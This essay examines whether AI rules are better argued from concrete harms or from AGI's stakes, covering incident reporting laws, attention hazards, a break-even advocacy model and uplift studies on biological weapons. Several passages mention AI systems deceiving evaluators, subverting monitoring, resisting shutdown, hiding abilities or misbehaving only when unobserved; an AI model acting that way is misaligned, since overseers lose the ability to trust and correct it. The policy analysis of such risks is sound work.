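# Governing AI Through Concrete Near-Term Risks Instead of AGI Stakes

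## What it means to govern AI through concrete risks

Governing AI through concrete risks means justifying rules for the most capable AI systems by specific, recognisable harms, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and danger to children. Advocates of this approach say little about the prospect that AI will match or far exceed human intelligence, or about how that might affect human survival and the balance of world power. Some think the nearer harms matter more. Others worry most about very powerful AI but argue from the nearer harms because they fear that a government that sees AI as a decisive advantage will race to gain it. They hope to get reporting duties, testing staff and regulators in place without setting off that race.

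Advocates of incident reporting can choose among many risks when they argue for it. The policy requires a company that develops an advanced model to tell a public authority when something goes seriously wrong with it, much as the operators of nuclear plants must. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote for the state's governor, gives administrative reasons for such a system. Reports let officials and companies learn from failures, and they narrow the gap between what industry and government know. These reasons apply whichever failure one fears, but legislators usually want to know what emergency the policy addresses.

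Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that a company write a "national security case" before it releases a model. This is a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable danger, for instance because it cannot help a technical user with no security training to find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument counts as an incident. The company then has 24 hours to notify an agency, which may examine the model and order every relevant developer to tighten its procedures. Ortega argues that AI could help malicious people start a pandemic or bring down an electricity grid, causing thousands of deaths within months, which would put AI development in the same class as nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens. Ortega's third concern, introduced with "More speculatively",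 is that an AI system might itself escape control. Companies have framed their own arrangements in a similar way. The Future of Life Institute (2025), in *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, describes an information-sharing agreement among developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The agreement is narrowly scoped to national security and public safety, and its examples are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and advanced cyber threats.

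The emergency could also be superintelligence. The argument is that developers are trying to build systems that outthink the people who supervise them, and that the first signs of such a system hiding its abilities or resisting shutdown will appear inside a company, where outsiders can't see them. The American bill closest to this view is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It goes beyond a reporting duty and would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy to gather data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". The bill lists loss of control first among these incidents. The programme would also help Congress judge whether AI might reach "artificial superintelligence", and would draft options for managing it, including nationalisation.

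People who start from superintelligence tend to want more and earlier disclosure. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040 through near-total openness about AI research. In Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, an employee of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, defends that openness by describing the alternative. When METR asked companies about the risk of losing control of their models, it had to show in advance how each question bore on that risk, which left no room to discover problems nobody had thought of. The same employee expects that governments will probably have to settle for outside auditing. Incident reports are even less suited to finding unforeseen problems, since they reach an official only after someone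 has recognised an incident.

Still, the two arguments can lead to similar lists of risks. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) is about a single government-led effort to build very powerful AI. For its reporting thresholds, it points to existing work on CBRN misuse as well as on autonomy and deception.

Ortega's argument is an example of concrete-risk framing, which justifies AI rules by specific harms and does not emphasize the wider stakes of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, while a superintelligent, or superhuman, system far exceeds the best human experts across most fields. AGI-stakes framing justifies rules by the prospect of either one, including extinction and shifts in world power. Two bills set a lower threshold for superintelligence. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, a system can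 count as superintelligent if it matches people across most domains, works autonomously for long stretches, and could potentially modify itself to get around human control. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar in 2026, would accept human-level performance across "a broad range" of tasks. Both bills could therefore cover AGI before any system far exceeded human ability.

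A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models. Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool, and uplift is the extra ability a person gains from a model compared with other available tools. Loss of control is a situation in which a system acts against its developer's or user's wishes and they cannot reliably stop it. This term fits neither framing neatly because it covers both an AI agent that ignores its instructions and wrecks a hospital's records, which is a concrete harm, and an AI system that permanently takes power from humanity, which is the central case of AGI-stakes framing. Much legislative drafting depends on the term covering both cases.

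### Three versions of the strategy

People who recommend concrete-risk framing do so for reasons that are easy to run together.

One version of this position, the merits version, holds that the concrete harms matter most in their own right. Its best evidence is on crime. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which draws on the OECD's monitor of AI incidents up to the end of August 2026, finds strong evidence of cyberattacks and fraud, with many incidents and rapid growth. On biology, it relies instead on a warning from experts that better models are lowering the expertise an attacker needs. Someone who holds the merits version can accept these differences in evidence as they stand and regulate accordingly, without taking a view on AGI.

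A call to "focus on real harms" can be a demand for civil rights enforcement or for a classified weapons laboratory, depending on which harms are meant. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three camps in the debate over AI risk: people who fear extinction, people who want to accelerate AI, and critical scholars who study surveillance, labour exploitation and racial bias. The critical scholars are the most determined advocates of attending to present harms, but the harms they study are mostly missing from bills about bioweapons. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each camp's story narrows the policies that governments consider. However, they studied only one manifesto per camp, which is enough to show how the stories differ but not how they affect policy.

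In the groundwork version, addressing concrete harms first prepares the way for larger questions. Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that once a statute exists, legislators can amend it to meet a new threat instead of writing one from scratch. They add that some precautions help with both concrete harms and larger risks. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, can reveal both toxic outputs and how the model behaves in unfamiliar situations. The argument is plausible, though they give no example of a legislature that later widened a narrow technology law. They don't recommend silence about catastrophic risk, because they think acknowledging it brings attention, money and political momentum to regulation generally.

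People whose first concern is extinction use the same reasoning about institutions. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) welcomes the senators' programme as a domestic "institutional foundation" for governing advanced AI. People can therefore support building institutions now while also talking about superintelligence.

The stand-in version makes the strategy controversial. In this version, the speaker talks about a concrete harm in place of a fear that he or she prefers not to stress. The reason is usually an attention hazard, the danger that drawing attention to an idea will lead others to act on it harmfully. Here, the idea is that whoever leads in AI will gain a strategic advantage, meaning military, economic or political power over everyone else. A senator who is told that AI could end the world may also conclude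 that it could win the next war. Advocates disagree about whether holding back in this way is wise, or even honest.

It is hard to say how common the stand-in version is, because anyone who practises it has a reason not to announce it. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit that has been open about its fear of extinction from AI, illustrates the difficulty. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a one-sentence statement, signed by leading scientists and company heads, that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *AI Safety Newsletter #63* later explained California's incident-reporting rules using the examples of harm from unauthorised access to a model and loss of control of an AI agent, which governments should hear about before they "escalate into catastrophic outcomes". Those examples could be groundwork, tactful emphasis, or an accurate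 summary of a law about incidents.

A better way to tell the versions apart is to ask what an advocate would do if the concrete harm turned out to be small. Someone who supported the rule on its merits would want to drop it. Someone who supported it as groundwork would want to keep the office and change its task. Someone using the harm as a stand-in would presumably look for another harm.

### Three layers of framing

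Framing also often differs between the public argument for a rule, the wording of the statute and the work that the agency's staff do.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is the clearest case. A California State Senate press release from the sponsor's office gave CBRN threats, major cyberattacks and "loss of model control" as examples of incidents that companies would have to report. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence", yet it requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to subvert their monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Such deception is among the main worries of people who fear superintelligence, but the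 statute covers it in the language of industrial safety and sets a 15-day deadline for reporting it.

In February 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* justified the new name by citing chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle added that the institute's work "won't change". But the same announcement ruled out a focus on bias, and eWeek noted that the institute had begun with the aim of exploring all the risks, including social harms. Work on the most extreme risks did continue. Three months later the institute's alignment team published a research agenda on AI systems that pursue a harmful course of action outside human control, which said that "No known technical mitigations are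 reliable past AGI." The institute has since recruited separately for a team to counter misuse and for teams to counter loss of control, as it explains in *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*. A voter who read only the February announcement would have had little idea that the institute worked on loss of control.

The American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has gone the other way and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST says it is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Although the new name refers to superintelligence, its evaluations cover the same risks officials assigned it under its previous name. In the new text, they replaced "AI" with "SI".

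The extinction statement appeared in May 2023, and Britain launched its institute that November. Kyle renamed it in February 2025. On 29 September 2025 California enacted SB 53, and Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill the same day. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The AI Futures Project published its plan in July. In August the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their ban on superintelligence, and Common Dreams reported that two other members of the House introduced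 a Stop Rogue AI Act with voluntary guidelines for AI agents. On 29 September the White House unveiled a "super intelligence" order and an industry accord (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026).

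### Two tests

Whether concrete-risk framing avoids advertising strategic advantage is a test mainly of the public argument. The fair comparison is with AGI-stakes framing, since all advocacy for AI policy draws some attention to AI. Even a focus on harms short of extinction can fail the test. When Britain renamed its institute, the research group AI Now, which is critical of the technology industry, pointed to the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory and saw a government turning towards the use of frontier AI in defence. An official who learns that a model can break into a power company's network also learns that other countries' power companies may be vulnerable. The test also depends on what governments already believe. By November 2026 an American federal office had "Super Intelligence" in its name, so an advocate in Washington would have concealed little by avoiding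 the term.

The other test is whether the institutions that this framing creates can later handle superhuman systems. That depends more on the statute and the agency's daily work than on speeches. An office might become very good at counting frauds and still lack the legal power, access or scientific methods to examine a system more capable than its own examiners. UK AISI has written that current methods for controlling untrustworthy AI do not reliably scale past a certain level of capability. A grander name does not fill these gaps. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described CAISSI as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. Small drafting choices may matter more. Ortega's reporting scheme covers only models that companies have released to the public. California also requires large developers to send the state summaries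 of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This matters because a superhuman system would probably do its first work inside the company that developed it.

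## How talk of AGI's stakes could speed up a race

The case for saying little about AGI depends on a prediction that people will remember how powerful it could be and miss why it could be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, illustrates this in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* with a story about two friends. One wants the other to worry that AI could become enormously powerful within their lifetimes and that building it in haste could be dangerous. Nobody worries about a technology they expect to amount to little, so the speaker starts with AI's power. It is easy to see why a machine that did the work of a thousand scientists would matter. The danger is harder to grasp because it rests on technical arguments about how a system might acquire goals its developers never intended and then hide them. The listener takes in only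 the first point and sets out to help the right people build powerful AI first.

The listener has adopted what Karnofsky calls the competition frame, in which the main question is who builds powerful AI. People who see it this way tend to want more investment in their own country's developers and a harder line against rivals. Those in the caution frame mainly ask whether a rush to build powerful AI will leave everyone worse off, and they tend to want less money going into AI, common safety standards and better relations between the major powers. Karnofsky is drawn to both frames, but he expects most people to give competition too much weight.

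Karnofsky worries most about national security officials, whose culture he sees as preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries and less interested in dangers to the whole world, such as pandemics. They may conclude that if AI is dangerous, their side had better build it first. He writes that he has seen something like this happen in several significant cases, but he declines to describe them, so nobody else can check whether the warnings caused the racing.

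The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) had already named the general problem "attention hazard" in *Information Hazards*. He points out that people who want to do harm have countless methods to choose from, and that a warning can shorten their search. If a country's defenders talk mostly about viral attacks, for instance, an enemy may infer that viruses are more promising than explosives. Discussing an idea can therefore add to the danger even when the idea is already public, because discussion can make it more prominent in people's minds.

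Bostrom's example involves an enemy, whereas the listener in Karnofsky's story means well. Another passage in Bostrom, closer to the worry about AGI, describes how a country with a large lead in military technology can end up worse off by advancing further, because its discoveries leak and both sides then get more destructive weapons sooner. A government could harm itself this way even if its motives were entirely defensive.

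Bostrom doesn't try to weigh such hazards against the benefits of openness. He also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because people take the secrecy as a sign of its value. Advocates who avoid the subject of AGI run the same risk if officials find out why.

Karnofsky's own advice gives little support to concrete-risk framing. He is wary of messages that dwell on how powerful AI will be, but also of messages that stress its easily understood dangers, because calling AI dangerous implies that it is powerful. People who have heard only about the simple dangers may also relax too soon. He fears that developers will train AI systems until worrying incidents become rare, and that some systems will have learned to misbehave only when nobody can catch them. He would rather explain how AI could turn on the people who build it, because that gives them less reason to be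 first. Someone who talks about bioweapons to avoid a race therefore shares his concern about racing but doesn't follow his advice.

### The valley of doom

An advocate of slowing AI has extended the worry from individual listeners to governments, with a model that relates safety to how "awake" a government is to AGI. When officials hardly think about AGI, ordinary worries can still slow AI down. The safest outcomes come when officials understand AGI fully and may accept drastic restraint. Shortly before that point is a "valley of doom", where officials believe in AGI enough to want it but do not yet grasp how it could destroy them. Each of the model's three routes to slower development depends on how awake a government is.

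The route closest to concrete-risk framing relies on general worries. Voters become angry about lost jobs, deepfakes, fraud or harm to children, and politicians respond with rules that slow AI companies down. Public unease has already held back nuclear power, and genetically modified crops in Europe, without most people fearing extinction. But such a coalition may care mainly about products that reach the public, so a company could obey strict rules on its chatbots while building far more capable systems for internal use. The route also fails if securitisation goes far enough, meaning that officials come to treat AI as a matter of national survival that justifies exceptional measures. They can then dismiss complaints about jobs.

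Concern about existential risk can also lead officials to see AI itself, instead of China, as the threat to survival. This can happen when awareness is low. The founding of Britain's AI Safety Institute is an example in the model, because a few people worried about extinction managed to act while AGI was a minor concern for the rest of government. It can also happen when awareness is very high and fear of AI overcomes rivalry. At levels in between, rivalry tends to win. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, which failed even though its negotiators recognised the danger of nuclear weapons.

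An AI disaster might not push a government along this route. If the public blamed terrorists or a foreign power, the obvious response would be to build better AI for defence.

National security can be a reason to slow down, and it is the only route to restraint still open in the valley. One argument is that rival states would sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence, so nobody could expect to finish one. Another is that superintelligence would endanger whichever country built it. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted restraint for similar reasons in 1972, when they agreed to limit missile defences. But this case for restraint is easily undermined. A government might carry on if it thought it could protect its data centres under a mountain, or if it suspected China of hiding some.

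Under this model, advocates may sometimes be right to tell governments about AGI's stakes. They have to judge whether they can persuade officials to restrain AGI rather than race to build it, and whether relying on ordinary worries about AI is safe enough. If those worries would never slow AI enough to prevent a catastrophe, staying silent about AGI would only avoid speeding up a race.

The weakest part of the model is its horizontal axis, which represents how awake a government is. Nobody has measured this, and "awake" combines several beliefs: that superintelligence is possible, that it is urgent, that it would bring a decisive strategic advantage, and that something connected with it threatens survival. The model's proposer concedes that the concept is confused. An official who believes AI could escape human control but doubts it would ever bring lasting military dominance would count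 as only half awake, yet would have little reason to race. Which of these beliefs officials acquire first may matter more than how many they hold, and advocates have some control over which comes first.

### A break-even calculation

In a hypothetical case, an advocate briefs 100 officials about AGI and persuades all of them that it matters. Each official who then chooses caution brings a benefit B, and each who chooses competition brings a harm H. If c is the share who choose caution, the briefing's average value per official is cB − (1 − c)H, which is positive only when c is greater than H/(B + H).

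Suppose that a racing official does twice as much harm as a cautious one does good, so that B is 1 and H is 2. Then c, the share of officials who choose caution, must exceed two thirds for the advocacy to do more good than harm. If 60 out of 100 officials choose caution, the benefit is 60 and the harm is 80, so the advocacy does net harm. If 70 do, the benefit is 70 and the harm is 60.

Nobody knows the real values, and one president may matter more than all 100 officials, but the formula still shows what the two sides disagree about. Advocates of silence about AGI think H is large or c is small. Karnofsky tries to raise c by demanding thorough explanation, so that listeners understand the problem well enough to defend a reasonable position in a detailed argument.

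The calculation also assumes that officials who hear nothing will do nothing. If a share q of them would race anyway, perhaps because a company has already briefed them, silence results in a loss of qH, and speaking is better whenever c exceeds (1 − q) × H/(B + H). If half of the officials would race anyway, the break-even share falls from two thirds to one third. If all of them would, persuading even one to be cautious is a gain.

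Two assumptions in this version favor the advocate: that committed racers are no harder to persuade than anyone else, and that a briefing never makes them race harder.

### Whether earlier warnings backfired

The history of the AI safety movement is the closest thing to a real test of these arguments. The AI researcher Richard Ngo uses "pessimization" to describe when a group brings about the opposite of what it wants. One of his examples, discussed in *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure*, is that many of the companies now recklessly building AI grew out of the community that warned against doing so.

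Ngo's explanation is that early advocates spread awareness of AGI without giving people much to do about it. Some people who became convinced that AGI was important responded by starting laboratories. On this account, awareness does harm mainly when it comes without concrete proposals. That would favour campaigners such as Sanders and Casar, who talk about superintelligence and also ask for a ban. In the calculation, a good proposal raises c. But it can't guarantee caution, because a senator may accept that superintelligence is coming, reject the ban and vote for a larger defence budget.

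Ngo also suspects that many tests for dangerous capabilities will end up helping developers build those capabilities. If so, concrete-risk framing has a similar problem, because it relies heavily on tests of what a model can do for an attacker.

*“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure* offers a less dramatic explanation. Advocates underestimated how many people would hear that AI was huge but miss that it was a threat. Opportunists also found that talk of safety could raise money. Campaigns often fail in such ways, and the fair comparison is with a world without these campaigners, where most of the people paying attention to advanced AI would have been optimists, who might have overlooked the risks until it was too late.

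Ngo agreed in the comments that people could use his concept to demoralise anyone who tries something difficult. He also accepted that it would count against the concept if he could not describe its mechanisms more precisely.

This exchange does not refute Karnofsky's mechanism, since both sides accept that some listeners heard only that AI would be powerful. They disagree about whether silence would have been better, and nobody can observe what would have happened in that case. Karnofsky rejects the view that raising awareness has done more harm than good so far. The founding of a few companies is also weak evidence about how governments would react. An entrepreneur who hears that AGI is possible can start a company within months, whereas an official has to persuade colleagues, some of whom may also have heard that AI would be dangerous.

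### What silence can still conceal

The most direct reply to those who advocate silence about AGI's stakes is that the race has already begun. The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 declared that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The president repeated the point that November in the order that launched the Genesis Mission, an AI-for-science programme (Ballotpedia, *Executive Order*). In May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements to put eight AI companies' systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security. An executive order the next month linked AI innovation to cybersecurity.

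Officials can also learn about AGI without safety campaigners. Microsoft AI, one of the companies trying to build superintelligence, calls the prize "enormous" in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, though it presents this as a prize for humanity and not for one country. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, explains how either the United States or China might gain or lose power as AGI develops. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, told readers of a defence magazine that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

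These examples show a race, but they don't make clear what countries are racing for. The *AI Action Plan* says that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and reap economic and security benefits. Countries could compete for that over decades, much as they compete in aircraft or semiconductors. A race for superintelligence would be more dangerous, because a government that expected the winner to gain a decisive advantage would have a strong reason to cut safety work near the end. Officials may be firmly committed to building the largest ecosystem and have barely considered a race for superintelligence.

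The American government now seems to take superintelligence seriously and to treat it as a competition. On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its purpose, as quoted in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". The members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists the vice president and the treasury secretary.

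The name is weaker evidence than it seems. Trump had ordered federal agencies a few days earlier to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The order defines the new term using the existing legal definition of AI, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives, so an email spam filter could qualify. The president also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The Pentagon now has a Super Intelligence Office, but its existing programmes "will continue uninterrupted under the new banner", according to an announcement carried by Soldier Systems (2026).

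Some politicians keep the two meanings apart. Giella reports that Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, told followers that Congress would use the new term only for a frontier model at or near superintelligence. Trump has praised the term as more accurate and said the technology might sometimes be "too super", which called for a little care. It is hard to tell from these remarks whether he has a view on loss of control.

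The Force was officially created to keep America in the lead, but its recommendations are still open to influence, and people outside government have already urged it in opposite directions. Frances Townsend, a former White House homeland security adviser, published *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win* (2026) in RealClearPolitics. Wasinger and Yang (2026), in *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, argue for caution, citing tests in which models tried to deceive their evaluators and resist shutdown. They note that the Force has 120 days to recommend what the federal government should do, reportedly including how companies report AI incidents, so it may end up proposing one of the standard concrete-risk policies. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, describes how an expert at the Council on Foreign Relations,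 a think tank, also wants the Force to take up dialogue with China.

In Washington, then, staying silent can no longer conceal the idea that leading in AI brings power. It might still draw less attention to the specific belief that AI could soon take over the research that improves it, giving the first country to get there an irreversible lead. Bostrom's point about salience applies here, since an official may have read about this idea in a magazine and never thought about it again. But one more advocate adds little to what the president and the companies already say publicly.

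The same advocate may add more to the case for caution. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the White House's September accord with AI companies as an agreement to "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Officials who hear mostly this get the first half of Karnofsky's message without the second. Some influential people do supply the second half. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned that humanity could hardly keep control of systems that improve themselves without limits, and groups such as MIRI say bluntly that they fear extinction. If advocates who share that fear talk only about fraud and bioweapons, officials will hear the warning from fewer people while the talk of power continues.

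Discretion makes more sense in countries where AGI is still a minor subject and no national project exists. Few officials there would race without encouragement, so q is low and a careless briefing could do real damage.

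## Biological weapons: what the evidence on AI assistance shows

Biological weapons became the leading argument for regulating frontier models before anyone had good evidence on whether AI helps people make them. A deliberately started pandemic could kill millions, and since Covid-19 most people can easily imagine one. Governments were already worried about biological weapons, and most had joined a treaty against them long before chatbots existed. California and New York both mention these weapons in their legal definitions of catastrophic risk.

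Textbooks and videos also explain virology, so whether AI adds to the danger depends on its uplift, meaning how much better people do with it than without it. To measure uplift, researchers randomly assign similar people to two groups and give both the same task. One group can use the internet, and the other can also use AI models. Graders who don't know which group produced which work score it against criteria fixed in advance, and the difference between the groups' scores is the uplift. Measured uplift depends on the participants as well as the model. If they ask poor questions or can't spot a wrong answer, researchers may find little uplift from a very capable system.

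### Attack plans and exam questions

The first sizeable studies appeared in early 2024 and tested planning on paper. RAND, an American research organisation, had 36 people plan biological attacks, some of them with one of two language models. Plans scored slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other, but neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, using a version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests. Accuracy scores, out of ten, were 0.88 points higher with the model for the biologists and 0.25 higher for the students, but these differences weren't statistically significant either. Those models are now obsolete, but the hint that experts gain more than beginners has become more important.

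In 2025 researchers introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of expert-written questions about practical laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

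In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether beginners could use such knowledge. They gave 57 people eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, with or without access to several of the leading models of mid-2025. Participants with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with an expert baseline, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet, though the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices were using them badly. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

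The multiplier sounds more alarming than the underlying scores. A sceptical review, *Novice Uplift?*, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so participants with AI still got most answers wrong.

### Novices in the laboratory

Someone who can answer questions about an experiment may still be unable to carry it out. Laboratory work takes manual skill and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong. Scientists call this tacit knowledge and usually learn it from other people. A 2025 pilot trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested whether AI helps with such work, but it had only ten participants, all employees, which was too few to show more than a hint of benefit.

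The best evidence comes from a much larger trial by Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model how scientists produce a virus. Half had only the internet, and the rest also had models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

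The trial could have missed a real effect of AI, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI was a hindrance, to 2.62.

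Even so, the result surprised people who follow the subject. Before it came out, biologists and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. In a METR essay (2026), someone who helped run the trial reports that several people lowered their risk estimates somewhat afterward.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits the idea that hands-on skill was the obstacle. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found another cause. One of the core tasks began with a planning stage that needed only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the AI users as passing this stage, but only 29 tried a plan that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, so the success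 rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count. People who planned well may also have been more careful at the bench, so the higher figure probably overstates how well novices in general would do. Still, many participants failed partly because a model gave them bad advice, which better models can fix.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. They think a new trial, which has yet to be run, could find more uplift.

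### What each result can justify

When models scored below experts on knowledge tests, developers could argue that the models would be of little use to an attacker. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, so the scores no longer support that argument, but a high score does not show that anyone could make a weapon with the model's help. A high score is a good reason to run a more realistic study. It may also be a good reason to start building safeguards, since METR notes that these take months to develop and should be ready before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

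A trial supports claims about the particular users, models and tasks it tests. Active Site's trial provides a good deal of evidence about beginners using mid-2025 AI, but very little about a trained biologist using a model released a year later. Trials are also slow and expensive. This one cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year, and companies released four new frontier models while it was running. METR proposes running a new trial about every six months to check whether the quicker tests are still informative.

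In their own assessments, AI developers now worry most about trained biologists. In June 2026, Anthropic assessed its Claude Mythos 5 model against two thresholds. It treated the model as having reached the lower one, which means the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups. In an earlier Anthropic trial, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on a planning exercise with a model's help and 0.37 without it, though even the best plans were not fully workable.

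Outsiders can't easily check such judgments. After reviewing the assessment for a later version, Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR urged Anthropic to develop new tests for the higher threshold with third parties, run larger studies with human participants and commission independent risk assessments. Some independent work exists. Britain's AI Security Institute has reported models that outperform PhD-level scientists at troubleshooting experiments. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, RAND, 2026) tested whether seven models could operate specialised biological design software, which normally takes expertise. The models could often pick a suitable program and run it, but most did not do so reliably, and the models that companies keep on their own servers frequently refused.

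Evidence from real use also points towards experts. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). A lot of legitimate science could also support weapons development, so these cases are weak evidence of intent. But the scientists already had the training that Active Site's volunteers lacked.

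### The sceptical case and its limits

Sceptics can make a strong case from these studies. The largest laboratory trial found that AI assistance had no significant effect on whether participants finished. The alarming results come from tests on a computer, and informed forecasters who expected similar results in the laboratory were wrong. The trial was also easier than a real attempt to make a weapon, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and never had to obtain materials or combine the steps into one project. No AI-assisted biological attack has come to light. Many scientists think existing safeguards are adequate, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026). On this view, bioweapons lead the debate because they are vivid, and regulators would do more good by focusing on fraud.

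The usual reply is that nobody can judge rare, extreme harms by how often they have happened. If the chance of a major attack were 1% a year, the chance of three years without one would be about 97%. If it were 5% a year, that chance would still be about 86%. The record so far is therefore weak evidence of which risk we face, yet if such an attack killed ten million people, the higher risk would mean 400,000 more expected deaths a year.

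The reply addresses the absence of attacks but not the trial, and the effect of that absence on advocates' credibility is a separate problem. On its own, the reply would justify guarding against any catastrophe that someone could describe. Regulators still need evidence that a particular danger is growing, and uplift studies are the best available source, though their results are only loosely linked to real attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical finding of fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

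The sceptical case is strongest for beginners using 2025 models, and it weakens as models stop giving bad advice. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn biosecurity officials against relying on laboratory inexperience as a security strategy. Neither the sceptics nor their opponents can cite a comparable trial with experts.

### What the concern has built

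Companies acted before the evidence was settled. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections that makes the model harder to steal and blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Zhang and colleagues report that the decision was based partly on Anthropic's own trials, which had shown that the model notably helped with planning how to acquire bioweapons. Anthropic was still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that required ASL-3 when it applied the protections, according to gentic.news. In 2026 it also added safeguards against novel weapons, even though it judged that Mythos 5 could not yet make the crucial difference in developing them.

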